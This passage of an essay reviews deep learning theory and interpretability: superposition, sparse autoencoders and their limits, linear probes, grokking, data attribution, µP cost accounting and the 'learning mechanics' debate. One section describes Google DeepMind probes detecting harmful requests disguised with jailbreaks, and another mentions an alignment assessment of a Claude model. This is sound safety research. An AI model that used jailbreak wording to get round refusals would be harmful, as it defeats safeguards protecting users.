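|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.213 | 0.107 |
| 10% | 0.0033 | 0.031 |
| 1% | 0.000033 | 0.0033 |

Sharing is better whenever p is below 4/7, or about 57%.

Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that grew quickly in the 2000s, covers the general case. If at most k of the n numbers in a list are not zero, an algorithm can recover the list from well-chosen measurements, each a weighted sum of the whole list. About k log(n/k) measurements, multiplied by a constant, are enough. For a million possible features with 100 active at once, k ln(n/k) is 100 × ln(10,000), or about 921. With a typical constant of 2, that makes about 1,840 measurements, or dimensions. Doubling the number of possible features adds only about 140 dimensions, while doubling the number active at once raises the total to about 3,400.

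### From a toy model to sparse autoencoders

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, checked whether networks learn to store features this way, which they called superposition. Their model squeezes n artificial features into m numbers and then tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction for one feature. Training minimises ΣIᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

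With five features and two dimensions, the model stored more features when they were active less often. When they were always active, it stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When each was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU step stored only the two most important.

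The pentagon shows why the ReLU matters. An active feature overlaps by 0.31 with its two neighbours and by −0.81 with the other two. The ReLU removes the negative signals, and a negative bias b can remove the small positive ones. If every direction has a squared length of 1.45 and b is −0.45, a feature with value 1 comes out as 1 and the other four as 0. But a feature with value 0.5 comes out as 0.28, so the reconstruction is approximate.

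In the smallest models, a feature switched abruptly from ignored to stored as the data became sparser. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) extends this analysis to equally important features and distinguishes two kinds of representation. In partial representation, the model overlaps some features and drops others, while in full representation it stores them all. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the inputs were sparse enough, individual neurons responded to several features, so superposition can support calculation as well as storage.

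Compressed sensing theory limits how many features a layer can hold. In the toy model, adding features also raises the number active at once, so the number a layer can hold grows only in proportion to its dimensions. Ignoring a constant factor, the limit is roughly 22 features per dimension if each feature is active 1% of the time, and about 1,100 if each is active 0.01% of the time. These are upper limits because the toy model has only one linear step and one ReLU, whereas recovery algorithms can search for the sparsest explanation of the measurements.

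Compressed sensing also assumes that the analyst knows the directions. An interpretability researcher has only the activations and must find both the directions and the features active on each input. This harder problem is sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied to natural images in 1996. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces sparse autoencoders directly to that work. Elhage and colleagues proposed sparse coding as one of three ways to deal with superposition. The others were to train models without superposition, which would probably perform much worse, and to change models so that sparse coding becomes easier.

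A sparse autoencoder turns the problem into ordinary network training. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard form:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here h is the activation of the network under study and ĥ is the reconstruction. The list z has many more entries than h, and σ keeps them at or above zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one candidate feature, and together the columns form the dictionary. In the original version, training minimises

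‖h − ĥ‖² + αΣzᵢ,

so the autoencoder must reconstruct the activation while keeping the total of z small, which pushes most entries to zero. The columns have a fixed length of 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could evade the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening them. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries.

### What sparse autoencoders have delivered

In 2024 Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Such demonstrations show that some features affect behaviour, but not that a sparse autoencoder is more useful than a simpler tool.

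The natural alternative to a sparse autoencoder is a linear probe, a classifier that uses labelled examples to find one direction for one concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they used validation data to pick the best of five standard methods, including logistic regression and boosted trees. They then repeated the selection with probes built on sparse autoencoder features added to the options. With plenty of data, the new probes scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average test performance. Adding them also didn't improve average performance when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, the new probes did no better when some labels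 were wrong and often did worse when the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

The team had expected readable features to help in these conditions. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared once the team found a strong baseline.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a similar experience in 2025 when they tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks (wording designed to get round a model's refusals) that were not in the training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. A probe using about 20 sparse autoencoder features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team made research on improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

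Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary linear probes on the reconstruction ĥ, with no limit on the number of features, and these did worse than probes on h. The autoencoder had evidently discarded information relevant to harmful intent. This comparison avoids a possible problem with the other experiments, which arguably test whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts. An autoencoder could find the right concepts and still fail such a test.

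Sparse autoencoders have been more helpful when researchers don't know what to look for. Smith and colleagues used them to find that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, which a probe could have relied on. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems using simpler methods. Anthropic lists sparse autoencoder features among the practical tools it tried in the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026.

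The same assessment used a newer method that drops the sparsity assumption. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The descriptions are easier to read than a list of features and aren't limited to a fixed dictionary, but they can include false details, so the team checks them with other methods.

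### Failures that theory could explain

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features, although they should find the same ones if the network has one true list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random starting weights. With a dictionary of 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features had a close match in the other autoencoder. For a 160-million-parameter model and a dictionary of about 33,000, the figure was 42%. Larger dictionaries overlapped less. Many unmatched features still had convincing descriptions, so a good description doesn't prove that a feature is a basic unit of the network.

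Theorists had reason to expect this. Results on sparse coding, including a 2015 proof by Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer, guarantee a unique dictionary only under conditions such as sufficiently sparse features and enough examples of them in varied combinations. Suppose instead that the network stores the day of the week as a position on a circle. Both coordinates are usually active, and many pairs of axes describe the circle about equally well, so the random starting weights determine which pair the autoencoder finds.

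Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another. Most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones were individually unpredictable, but together they occupied a smaller region of the activation space that was similar from run to run. Autoencoders trained on artificial data with known features confined to such a region likewise found the region but not the features.

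The instability is less of a problem than it looks from the raw percentages. Unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones and usually responded to surface patterns such as fragments of words. Removing them reduced accuracy much less than removing stable features did, even when the team removed four times as many to compensate. The team also built new dictionaries from features that recurred across runs, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

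The training objective explains another failure, which researchers call absorption. Suppose the network has one feature for "starts with L" and another for "lion", at right angles and each with strength 1. On the word "lion", an autoencoder that activates both incurs a penalty of 2α. If the dictionary's "lion" entry instead points halfway between the two directions, a single activation of √2 reconstructs the same vector with a penalty of 1.41α. Training therefore favours a "starts with L" feature that doesn't activate on "lion". A related effect is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones, because it has room for more special cases and each can reduce the penalty.

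Researchers described absorption and splitting after seeing them in trained autoencoders, so the calculation explains them after the fact. The warning about non-unique dictionaries came before those observations. Elhage and colleagues also pointed out in 2022 that nobody would know how many features to look for.

### The case against superposition

Nick Cammarata, who helped to introduce the superposition hypothesis and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the starting assumption rests on a misreading of the early evidence. In Cammarata's view, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed readable, but Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% are readable when the network has later architectural improvements and its size and training data stay the same. In preliminary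 checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main function when Cammarata counted positive and negative activity separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly.

Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata contrasts the 90% with a 2023 estimate of 1.7%, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two aren't directly comparable. Neurons' output directions must also still overlap, even if every neuron is perfectly clear. A typical transformer layer has several times as many neurons as the shared stream of activations they write to has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. If Cammarata is right, though, researchers can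 read many of a network's features from its neurons without training an autoencoder.

### Knowing what to look for

Researchers can sometimes use a theory of the task to predict which structure to expect. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. The network showed grokking, a delayed and sudden change from memorising to generalising.

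Modular addition works like moving round a clock face, and Fourier analysis describes it with waves. The network turned each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a few frequencies w = 2πk/113. It combined the inputs with standard identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

and scored each possible answer c by adding up cos(w(a + b − c)) over the frequencies. The correct answer makes every term equal to 1. With a single frequency of k = 1, an answer that is wrong by one would score 0.998, almost the same. With the five frequencies in the main network (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), the correct answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores about −2.

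Nanda's team didn't predict this algorithm before training. They noticed periodic patterns in the network and used Fourier analysis to interpret them. But the explanation implied that removing a key frequency would seriously harm the network's performance and removing other frequencies would not, and experiments confirmed both. The explanation also let the team measure the growth of the new circuit, which formed gradually, well before test accuracy jumped. The jump came as the network removed what it had memorised.

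Bilal Chughtai and colleagues then used representation theory, which extends Fourier analysis to other kinds of symmetry, to derive an algorithm for any finite group, and reported finding it in trained networks. Dashiell Stander and colleagues later argued that networks trained to combine permutations use a different algorithm, so an elegant theory can also mislead researchers. Some of the structure also appears in larger models. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers on a helix, with periods such as 10 and 100, and use it for ordinary addition.

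Adam Shai and colleagues made an advance prediction in 2024. They generated text from a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a letter at each step. An ideal predictor must track its belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far. One of their processes has three states. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 90% or moves to one of the other two, then emits the new state's own letter with probability 85%. If the first letter is A, equal starting probabilities become 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. A second A raises the first probability to 97.5%, whereas a B would change the three to about 36%, 59% and 5%.

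If we plot the beliefs for every possible sequence as points in a triangle, they form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues calculated this pattern from the process alone and predicted that a linear projection of a transformer's activations would reproduce it. The projection did reproduce it, and the match improved during training. In another process, some belief states imply the same next letter but different later ones. The transformer still represented these states differently, though the information was spread across several layers, so it had learned more about the process than it needed to predict the next letter.

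The same group later found this geometry in recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time. Applying the theory to full-sized language models is harder because nobody knows the process that generates natural text, so researchers can't calculate the expected geometry.

### Tracing behaviour back to training data

Another way to explain a prediction is to find the training examples responsible for it. The direct method is to remove some examples, retrain and see what changes, but doing this for every example would take too many training runs. In 2023 Sung Min Park and colleagues used the theory of the neural tangent kernel to develop TRAK, a method that needs less computation. The kernel measures the similarity of two examples by the dot product of their gradients, which list how strongly each weight affects the output. In the limit of very wide networks with frozen features, training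 the network is exactly equivalent to training a linear model with these gradients as inputs.

Real networks learn their features, so TRAK takes the gradients after training, when they reflect what the network has learned. It has four steps:

1. For each example, compute the gradient of the network's output at the trained weights.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it from millions of numbers to a few thousand, which I'll write as φ. This nearly preserves the dot products, for the same reason that many nearly perpendicular directions fit in one layer.
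3. Treat the network as a logistic regression on these shorter lists, and use a standard formula to estimate the effect of training example i on a new example z: φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(xᵢ)(1 − pᵢ). Φ contains the shortened gradients of all the training examples, and pᵢ is the probability the network gives to example i's correct label.
4. Average the estimates over several trained networks.

The last factor in the formula gives little influence to examples the network already predicts well. To test the scores, Park and colleagues retrained networks on random subsets of the data and checked how well the scores predicted the changes in output. With a handful of trained networks, TRAK predicted these changes as well as methods that needed thousands. It also worked on the language model BERT and on CLIP, which links images with text.

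In 2024 Logan Engstrom and colleagues used TRAK's estimates to choose pretraining text for language models. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the selected text did about as well on their benchmarks as a model trained on randomly chosen text with twice the compute. Simon and colleagues reasonably count data attribution among the tasks that theory has begun to help with. But the linear approximation makes TRAK less accurate. In 2025 Andrew Ilyas and Engstrom predicted the effects of training examples far more accurately by differentiating through the whole training run.

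### Toy models and elaborate theory

In an exchange with a commenter under *Quick Paper Review*, a critique of Simon and colleagues' paper, the reviewer says that toy models of superposition have arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because at least one leading AI company uses variants of sparse autoencoders in production. The reviewer adds that a toy model of linear networks is enough to derive much of µP, without the long calculations in the original papers.

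The toy model of superposition has changed how people study trained networks more than error bounds or the local learning coefficient have. It fits in two lines of algebra, and it led many researchers to try sparse autoencoders, which they could then apply to the largest models. But the wide use of a method is weak evidence that the theory behind it is correct. Sparse autoencoders can be useful for finding unexpected patterns even if Cammarata is right that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

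The contrast between simple and elaborate theory is also less clear than the reviewer suggests. Sparse coding long predates the toy model, and its harder mathematics gave better warning of what would go wrong. TRAK came from the theory of infinitely wide networks, and Shai and colleagues' fractal came from a mathematical theory of prediction. Researchers could use the toy model to come up with a tool, but they needed the harder theory to know when to trust the tool's output.

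## How to test whether theory pays off

Arguments about the value of theory tend to stall, with one side listing useful methods and the other denying that theory produced them. They are hard to settle because a method can work for reasons its inventors got wrong, and a correct theory can lead to nothing that anyone uses. Five tests could settle more of these arguments. Researchers have carried out parts of most of the tests, but they have rarely applied all five to the same method.

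### Tracing who knew what

For any method, a historian can look for the earliest theory that implies it, the earliest working version, and what practitioners were doing at the time. Published papers are a poor record of which came first, because authors sometimes get a result by experiment, derive it afterwards and present the derivation first. Code histories, lab notes and early drafts are better evidence.

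Theory deserves credit if it came first and determined some detail that practitioners had not tried, as with the voting weights in AdaBoost. It deserves much less if a working version already existed, or if people who didn't know the theory found the same method at about the same time.

The answer for µP is mixed. LessWrong user LawrenceC traces the method's origins in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Greg Yang built on Google Brain research into how signals travel through a randomly initialised network, and had worked with some of the researchers. He also extended a separate theory, from about 2018, of two-layer networks whose features change during training. *Tensor Programs V* presents hyperparameter transfer as the first major practical benefit of this line of work, so the theory preceded the full set of rules.

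But practitioners already knew to lower the learning rate for larger models. In the GPT-3 settings that OpenAI published in 2020, the width rises 16-fold from the smallest model to the largest, from 768 to 12,288, and the learning rate falls tenfold, from 0.0006 to 0.00006. µP would divide the hidden layers' rate by 16. The theory added separate rules for the other layers and a reason to expect the pattern to continue.

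It is harder to tell how long practitioners would have taken to find µP's rules without the theory. Researchers might get a rough answer by giving a computing budget to a language model trained only on text from before 2021 and seeing whether it finds the rules by experiment.

### Comparing theory with search at equal cost

A theory meant to save computing should improve results more than any other use of the same computing. To test this, two teams with equal computing budgets could train models, one choosing settings by theory and the other by experiment, and compare their final losses. The result will depend heavily on how the second team searches for settings.

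In *Tensor Programs V*, tuning the small model cost 7% as much as training the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. If one full-size run costs 100, some alternatives compare as follows:

| How the developer chooses the settings | Search | Final run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five full-size runs, keeping the best | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Search on a small model, transferred by µP | 7 | 100 | 107 |
| New formula fitted to 28 small runs | 7 | 100 | 107 |
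| Published formula, no new runs | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The 28 small runs could cover seven learning rates at each of four model sizes. If a typical small run uses a twentieth of the parameters and a twentieth of the text, it uses 0.25% of the full run's computation, so all 28 use about 7%.

µP saves 79% of the total cost compared with five full-size runs. It saves nothing compared with the new formula, and costs 7 more than the published one. The choice among the last three rows then depends on accuracy, because a bad learning rate has a cost too.

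*On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* measures this penalty as the extra training a model needs to reach the loss that the best learning rate would have given. For a model with 707 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, a formula fitted to runs of the same model on 5 and 8 billion tokens predicted too low a rate, and the penalty was 17%. When the team fitted the effective learning rate, which measures how far each step changes the direction of the weights, the penalty fell to 1.2%. If a published formula had the 17% penalty, the total in the last row of the table would rise to 117, well above µP's 107. With the 1.2% penalty, it would be about 101. µP may also miss the best rate, so its row needs a penalty as well.

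Published formulas can be less accurate outside the range of the data used to fit them. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) tested one such formula on models with 250,000 to 2 million parameters. The predicted learning rate was typically four times too high. The error shrank as the models grew, from about 5 times at the smallest size to 3.3 times at the largest.

The compute used by the search is also easy to miscount. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* gives the budget for its fits at 5 and 8 billion tokens as 13% of a full-size run, but this counts only one run for each amount of data. The team tried ten learning rates for each amount, so the search used as much compute as about 1.3 full-size runs. The 13% therefore isn't comparable to µP's 7%, which covers the whole search.

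The same accounting applies to Zhou and colleagues' experiment, in which a fitted formula outperformed µP. If all their models used a similar share of their parameters for each token, fitting the formula took up to about 0.9 times as much compute as training the 12-billion-parameter model. The µP search took about the same amount if they tuned the learning rate and initial weights separately, and more than three times as much as the full run if they tried every combination. Too little searching therefore does not explain µP's worse result. Both searches use a lot of compute for a single model, but a developer can reuse the results. If fitting a formula takes 90% of the compute of a full run, and the formula then sets the learning rate for ten models of that size, the fit adds only 9% to the compute for each model.

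Theory passes this test if using it gives a lower loss than the best cheap alternative at the same total cost. Beating five full-size runs is not enough, because few developers of large models would consider paying for them. The two teams' methods may also be hard to separate. For example, the effective learning rate gave the better fit, but the reason for using it came from theory. Normalisation layers cancel changes in the size of most weights, so only the direction of those weights matters.

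### Removing one ingredient at a time

A method that wins such a comparison may win for reasons unrelated to its derivation. Researchers can check this by removing parts of the method. They should first write down which parts are essential according to the theory and how much worse the model should do without each. They should also retune the other settings after each removal, because the old learning rate may suit only the complete method.

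Detecting small effects requires repeated runs. Suppose removing a part raises the loss by 0.01, and the losses of repeated runs of the same version have a standard deviation of 0.005. With one run of each version, the difference has a standard error of about 0.007, so it could easily be due to chance. With four runs of each, the standard error is about 0.0035, and the effect is fairly clear.

One part can also substitute for another. If either µP's scaling or a suitable warmup is enough to keep early training stable, removing them one at a time makes both look unimportant. Testing every combination avoids this mistake, and Kalra and Barkeshli did this for four of µP's rules. But four parts have 16 combinations and ten have 1,024, so this quickly takes too much compute.

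Researchers can also replace a part with something that should work equally well if the theory is wrong. The experiment that added noise after batch normalisation tested the original explanation similarly, by keeping the method but removing its supposed benefit. The theory gains support if the method fails without the parts that should be essential, and loses support if the benefit survives or comes from something the inventors added for convenience, such as the small groups of examples in sharpness-aware minimisation.

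### Recording predictions before the experiment

Publishing a prediction before the experiment keeps theorists from adjusting their assumptions to fit the result. The published prediction should include the quantity to be measured, its predicted value, the margin of error and the exact training setup, and the theorist should commit to reporting failed predictions.

Precise predictions test a theory much better than vague ones. Suppose earlier measurements of a scaling exponent are spread evenly between 0.10 and 0.35. A theorist who predicts the exponent for a new dataset to within 0.01 has an 8% chance of being right by luck. The chance of being right by luck on three unrelated datasets is about 0.05%. A theorist who predicts only that larger models will have lower loss will almost certainly be right, even if the theory is wrong.

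The prediction should also beat a simple forecast, such as the average exponent for similar datasets or a straight line through past results. Otherwise the theory may be correct but unnecessary. Information about the answer can also leak into the inputs. For example, Cagnetta and colleagues took one input to their data exponent from the losses of their own trained models. A stricter test would take that input from one set of models and predict the exponent for a different architecture or for much more data.

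Simon and colleagues consider predicting scaling exponents from first principles a decisive test for theories of scaling laws. They also describe a broader conjecture, the Discretization Hypothesis, which treats practical networks as approximations of infinitely large ones, much as a weather model uses a grid to approximate the continuous atmosphere. If so, a smaller network should cost less but usually perform worse. According to Simon and colleagues, the hypothesis would be false if finite size brought a general benefit that nothing else could provide. It's hard to prove that nothing else could provide it, so a useful advance prediction would have to be narrower, for example that a particular error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the network's width.

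### Checking a measure on networks with a known mechanism

Testing an interpretability measure requires a model whose workings are already known. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that translates short, readable programs into the weights of a transformer. A researcher who compiles a program this way knows which components carry out each step. A second researcher can then apply the measure to the transformer without seeing the program, and the first can score the result.

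Suppose a network has 100 components and only ten of them affect its output. Picking ten at random finds one of these on average. If the local learning coefficient ranks eight of them in its top ten, it is a good measure. But if total curvature, which is easier to calculate, also finds eight, singular learning theory has added nothing. The results for Pythia-1B showed why it is essential to compare against a simpler measure.

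Networks with random weights are another useful control. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of trained image networks and found that some popular methods for highlighting important pixels gave nearly the same pictures as before, so those pictures could not have shown what the networks had learned. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers produced features that seemed about as interpretable as those from trained transformers, at least by standard automatic scores.

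The main weakness of this test is that compiled networks are unusually tidy. Tracr normally gives each variable its own dimensions, so a measure that works there might fail on a network with superposition. Rohan Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this in 2024 by training networks to follow a chosen circuit, which gives more realistic weights. Researchers can also use networks that someone has already reverse-engineered, such as those that learned modular addition, but the explanation they check the measure against is then itself an interpretation. In either case, they should tune the measure on some networks and test it on others. Success would show that the measure can work, while repeated failure on such simple networks would be a strong reason not to trust it on large ones.

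### Survivorship bias

AdaBoost, AdaGrad and µP are well known because they worked. If we start from famous methods and look for the theory behind them, we miss the theories that never produced a useful method. This survivorship bias makes theory look more productive than it is. A list of successes can show that theory sometimes helps, but not how often.

Sampling papers by a fixed rule would correct this. For example, researchers could draw 200 papers at random from the proceedings of the Conference on Learning Theory between 2005 and 2014. Two people would then independently judge whether each paper led to a method in use, a confirmed prediction, a warning that saved others effort, or none of these. They would do the same for 200 experimental papers from the same years, since most of those probably led to none of these either.

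The sample would need to be large. If 3 of the 200 theory papers led to a method in use, the estimated success rate would be 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 4.3%. To reliably distinguish a rate of 1.5% from one of 3%, researchers would need around 1,500 papers of each kind. They should also consider the size of each success, because a single idea as widely used as AdaGrad's separate step sizes could justify hundreds of papers that nobody used.

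A short follow-up period would create the opposite bias. The Google Brain work on signals in random networks began in 2016, six years before *Tensor Programs V*. LawrenceC traces a related theory of infinitely wide networks to a 1994 paper by Radford Neal. Someone who scored these papers after five years would have counted them as practical failures.

### The dispute over "learning mechanics"

All five tests bear on an argument that began in April 2026, when Simon and colleagues proposed that a "learning mechanics" is emerging. They set seven criteria for it. The theory should start from the basic equations of training, make quantitative statements, and agree with repeatable measurements. It should describe training, internal representations and final weights together, and be simple enough to build intuition. It should also be useful to engineers and explicit about where it stops working.

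They don't claim that any current theory meets all seven, but they cite scaling laws, hyperparameter transfer, data attribution and some optimisers as evidence that theory has already been useful. They hope that a mature theory will greatly reduce tuning, help developers design datasets, and give safety research a firmer foundation.

Simon and colleagues also respond to the complaint that decades of work have produced no general theory. They argue that the success of deep learning is recent, that far more researchers now study it, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They accept a second objection, that the networks theorists understand are far simpler than language models, but point out that a theory of one part, such as the learning rate, can help before anyone understands the whole. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology,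 and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology, and expect to need all three.

In *Quick Paper Review*, LawrenceC argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained phenomena that experimenters had already found. LawrenceC accepts µP as an exception but argues that practitioners could have found such rules by experiment or with a simple toy model. LawrenceC also reports hearing from engineers that academic theories of this kind have not been useful for large language models. Finally, LawrenceC criticises the programme's modest ambitions, since learning mechanics would not reveal the algorithm inside any particular network or let anyone audit that network.

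The engineers' testimony is informal, and Muon, which developers have used for very large language models, is a counterexample if it counts as learning mechanics. The review doesn't discuss Muon or data attribution. But Simon and colleagues are also generous in listing scaling laws, whose practical success came mostly from measurement. Part of the disagreement is about what to call theory. The rest is about what would have happened without it, and neither side has run a comparison with equal resources or tried to reconstruct the history systematically.

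LawrenceC reread the literature and, a few days later, published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, which partly withdrew the criticism. LawrenceC had thought of µP as one brilliant person's work, but now saw it as the product of a research tradition that had made cumulative progress and confirmed predictions. LawrenceC still thought that a theory explaining why networks generalise, or which features they learn, was far from established. This seems a fair reading of the evidence, though LawrenceC credits theory for one line of research and says little about the rest.

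A commenter on the original review drew a different conclusion from theory's limited influence on the largest models. The commenter argued that learning theory is already sophisticated, so the missing complexity seems to be in the data. Theorists would therefore need to explain what text about one task has in common with text about another, for example why writing Ruby code is closer to writing Python than to designing a jet turbine.

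LawrenceC replied that theory was also sophisticated in 2016, and that the experiments with random labels had already shown that an explanation of generalisation must refer to what the network is learning. A theory of data might also be no more useful than a theory of training. And data can't be the whole explanation, since some systems learn nothing from any amount of text. Simon and colleagues want theories of both data and learning. The best support for the commenter's view is Cagnetta and colleagues' exponent, which depends on measured properties of the text. It is one of the few theoretical results on language models that predict a number, so more work on data seems worthwhile even if it cannot replace a theory of training.

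### Steam engines, aeroplanes and the Sun

Simon and colleagues compare deep learning with steam engines and aeroplanes. Both comparisons are partly right, but the history of those technologies gives less reason to expect theory to pay off soon.

Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712. James Watt's separate condenser, invented in 1765, cut coal use by more than half. From 1811 engineers in Cornwall published monthly figures for the work their pumping engines got from each bushel of coal, and by the 1840s the average work per bushel had more than tripled. They achieved most of this gain by comparing designs, much as AI developers compare models on benchmarks. Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824, 112 years after Newcomen's engine, and few engineers read it at the time.

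Thermodynamics eventually led to new machines. In the 1890s, Rudolf Diesel set out to build an engine based on Carnot's ideal cycle. His original plan was impractical and he had to change it, but the engine tested in 1897 turned about 26% of its fuel's energy into work, far more than the steam engines of the time. Similarly, µP is a valuable method that came from theory, even though it didn't work exactly as derived.

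Theory helped aviation much sooner. In 1901 the Wright brothers tested about 200 wing shapes in a small wind tunnel because published data on lift had misled them. Martin Kutta published a formula for lift in 1902, a year before the Wrights' first powered flight, but they did not use it. By 1918 Ludwig Prandtl had a theory of wings that designers could use. It showed, for example, that at the same lift and speed, a longer wingspan reduces one important kind of drag.

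Aerodynamics is also the closer parallel, because the equations for the flow of air had been known since the 1840s but were too hard to solve, and progress came from finding good approximations. Simon and colleagues say that deep learning researchers similarly know the exact rule for every weight update and can measure every weight, but that the combined behaviour is too complex to calculate. Earlier fluid theory also produced a result comparable to a vacuous bound. In 1752 Jean d'Alembert proved that a body moving steadily through an ideal fluid without friction meets no drag, which was mathematically sound but useless for designing ships.

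These examples show that theory can still succeed after a long delay, but not that it probably will, because people choose them knowing how they ended. This is survivorship bias again. A fair test would list technologies that worked before anyone could explain them, then count how many improved because of a later theory.

A commenter on LawrenceC's *The paper that killed deep learning theory* offered another analogy, in which physicists before the Second World War try to find out whether the Sun will destroy the Earth. They had rough approximations, an exact theory of hydrogen and several limiting cases, none of which explained the Sun as a whole. It would have been wrong to dismiss these tools, because they led to the theories that did explain it.

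LawrenceC replied that physicists had already achieved much more than this suggests. By the 1930s they knew what the Sun was made of. They also had good evidence that it got its energy by turning hydrogen into helium, since a helium nucleus weighs about 0.7% less than the four hydrogen nuclei that form it. In LawrenceC's view, deep learning's scaling laws are equivalent to astronomers' statistical laws, but its account of the mechanism is only rudimentary. LawrenceC prefers a comparison with Lord Kelvin, who estimated the Sun's age at about 20 million years without knowing about nuclear energy. More work with the same physics would not have corrected his estimate.

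LawrenceC therefore wants any broad new theory to offer either a clear insight that earlier learning theory lacked or interesting experimental results that give people reason to trust it. This standard is sensible for a theory meant to explain deep learning as a whole, but too strict for a local theory such as µP, which can save money without explaining why networks generalise.

### Theory produced by AI

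Simon and colleagues also consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people understand it. They answer that theory is already useful, that human experts will probably work alongside AI during a transition, and that people need a readable theory to oversee AI systems. LawrenceC found this their weakest reply, mainly because the two sides disagree about how useful current theory is.

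The forecast that human experts will stay involved may hold for a while, but AI is already doing some of the work, as with Høgsgaard's proof about AdaBoost. Deep learning is also unusually easy for AI to study, because a program can train small networks, record everything that happens and repeat the experiment thousands of times. AI systems seem likely to produce much of the next decade's learning theory.

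Making proofs easier to produce wouldn't necessarily make theory more valuable compared with experiment, because AI agents can also run and analyse searches for good settings. If an agent can fit a reliable formula overnight on small models, a derivation has to offer something more, such as a way to predict when the formula will fail. A correct proof can also rest on assumptions that don't describe real training. Computer checking would catch errors like the one in Kingma and Ba's proof for Adam, but only experiments could reveal why µP's assumption about alignment fails. Predictions made before the experiment will therefore matter more as proofs become easier to produce.

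Human understanding of a theory matters most where people must make the decision. A developer can use an AI-derived learning-rate rule without understanding it, because the training loss soon shows whether it worked. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release often has no such measurement. If only another AI could follow the theory, that person would have to rely on that AI's honesty and competence.

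### Whether capabilities benefit before safety

So far, the clearest gains from modern theory, including µP, Muon and data attribution, have made training cheaper or models stronger. A commenter on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* said that µP only keeps the sizes of a network's signals stable and seemed unlikely to lead to deep understanding relevant to safety. LawrenceC agreed that µP itself is not relevant to safety, and called it the main application of deep learning theory.

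We can reasonably expect this order because developers can measure training loss within hours or days, and a small improvement can save a company millions of dollars. A safety researcher who claims to have found the mechanism behind a model's behaviour usually has no known correct answer to check it against, so a wrong explanation can go unnoticed for years. Theories about whole-network averages, such as loss and sharpness, are also more useful for optimisation than for finding rare, dangerous behaviours.

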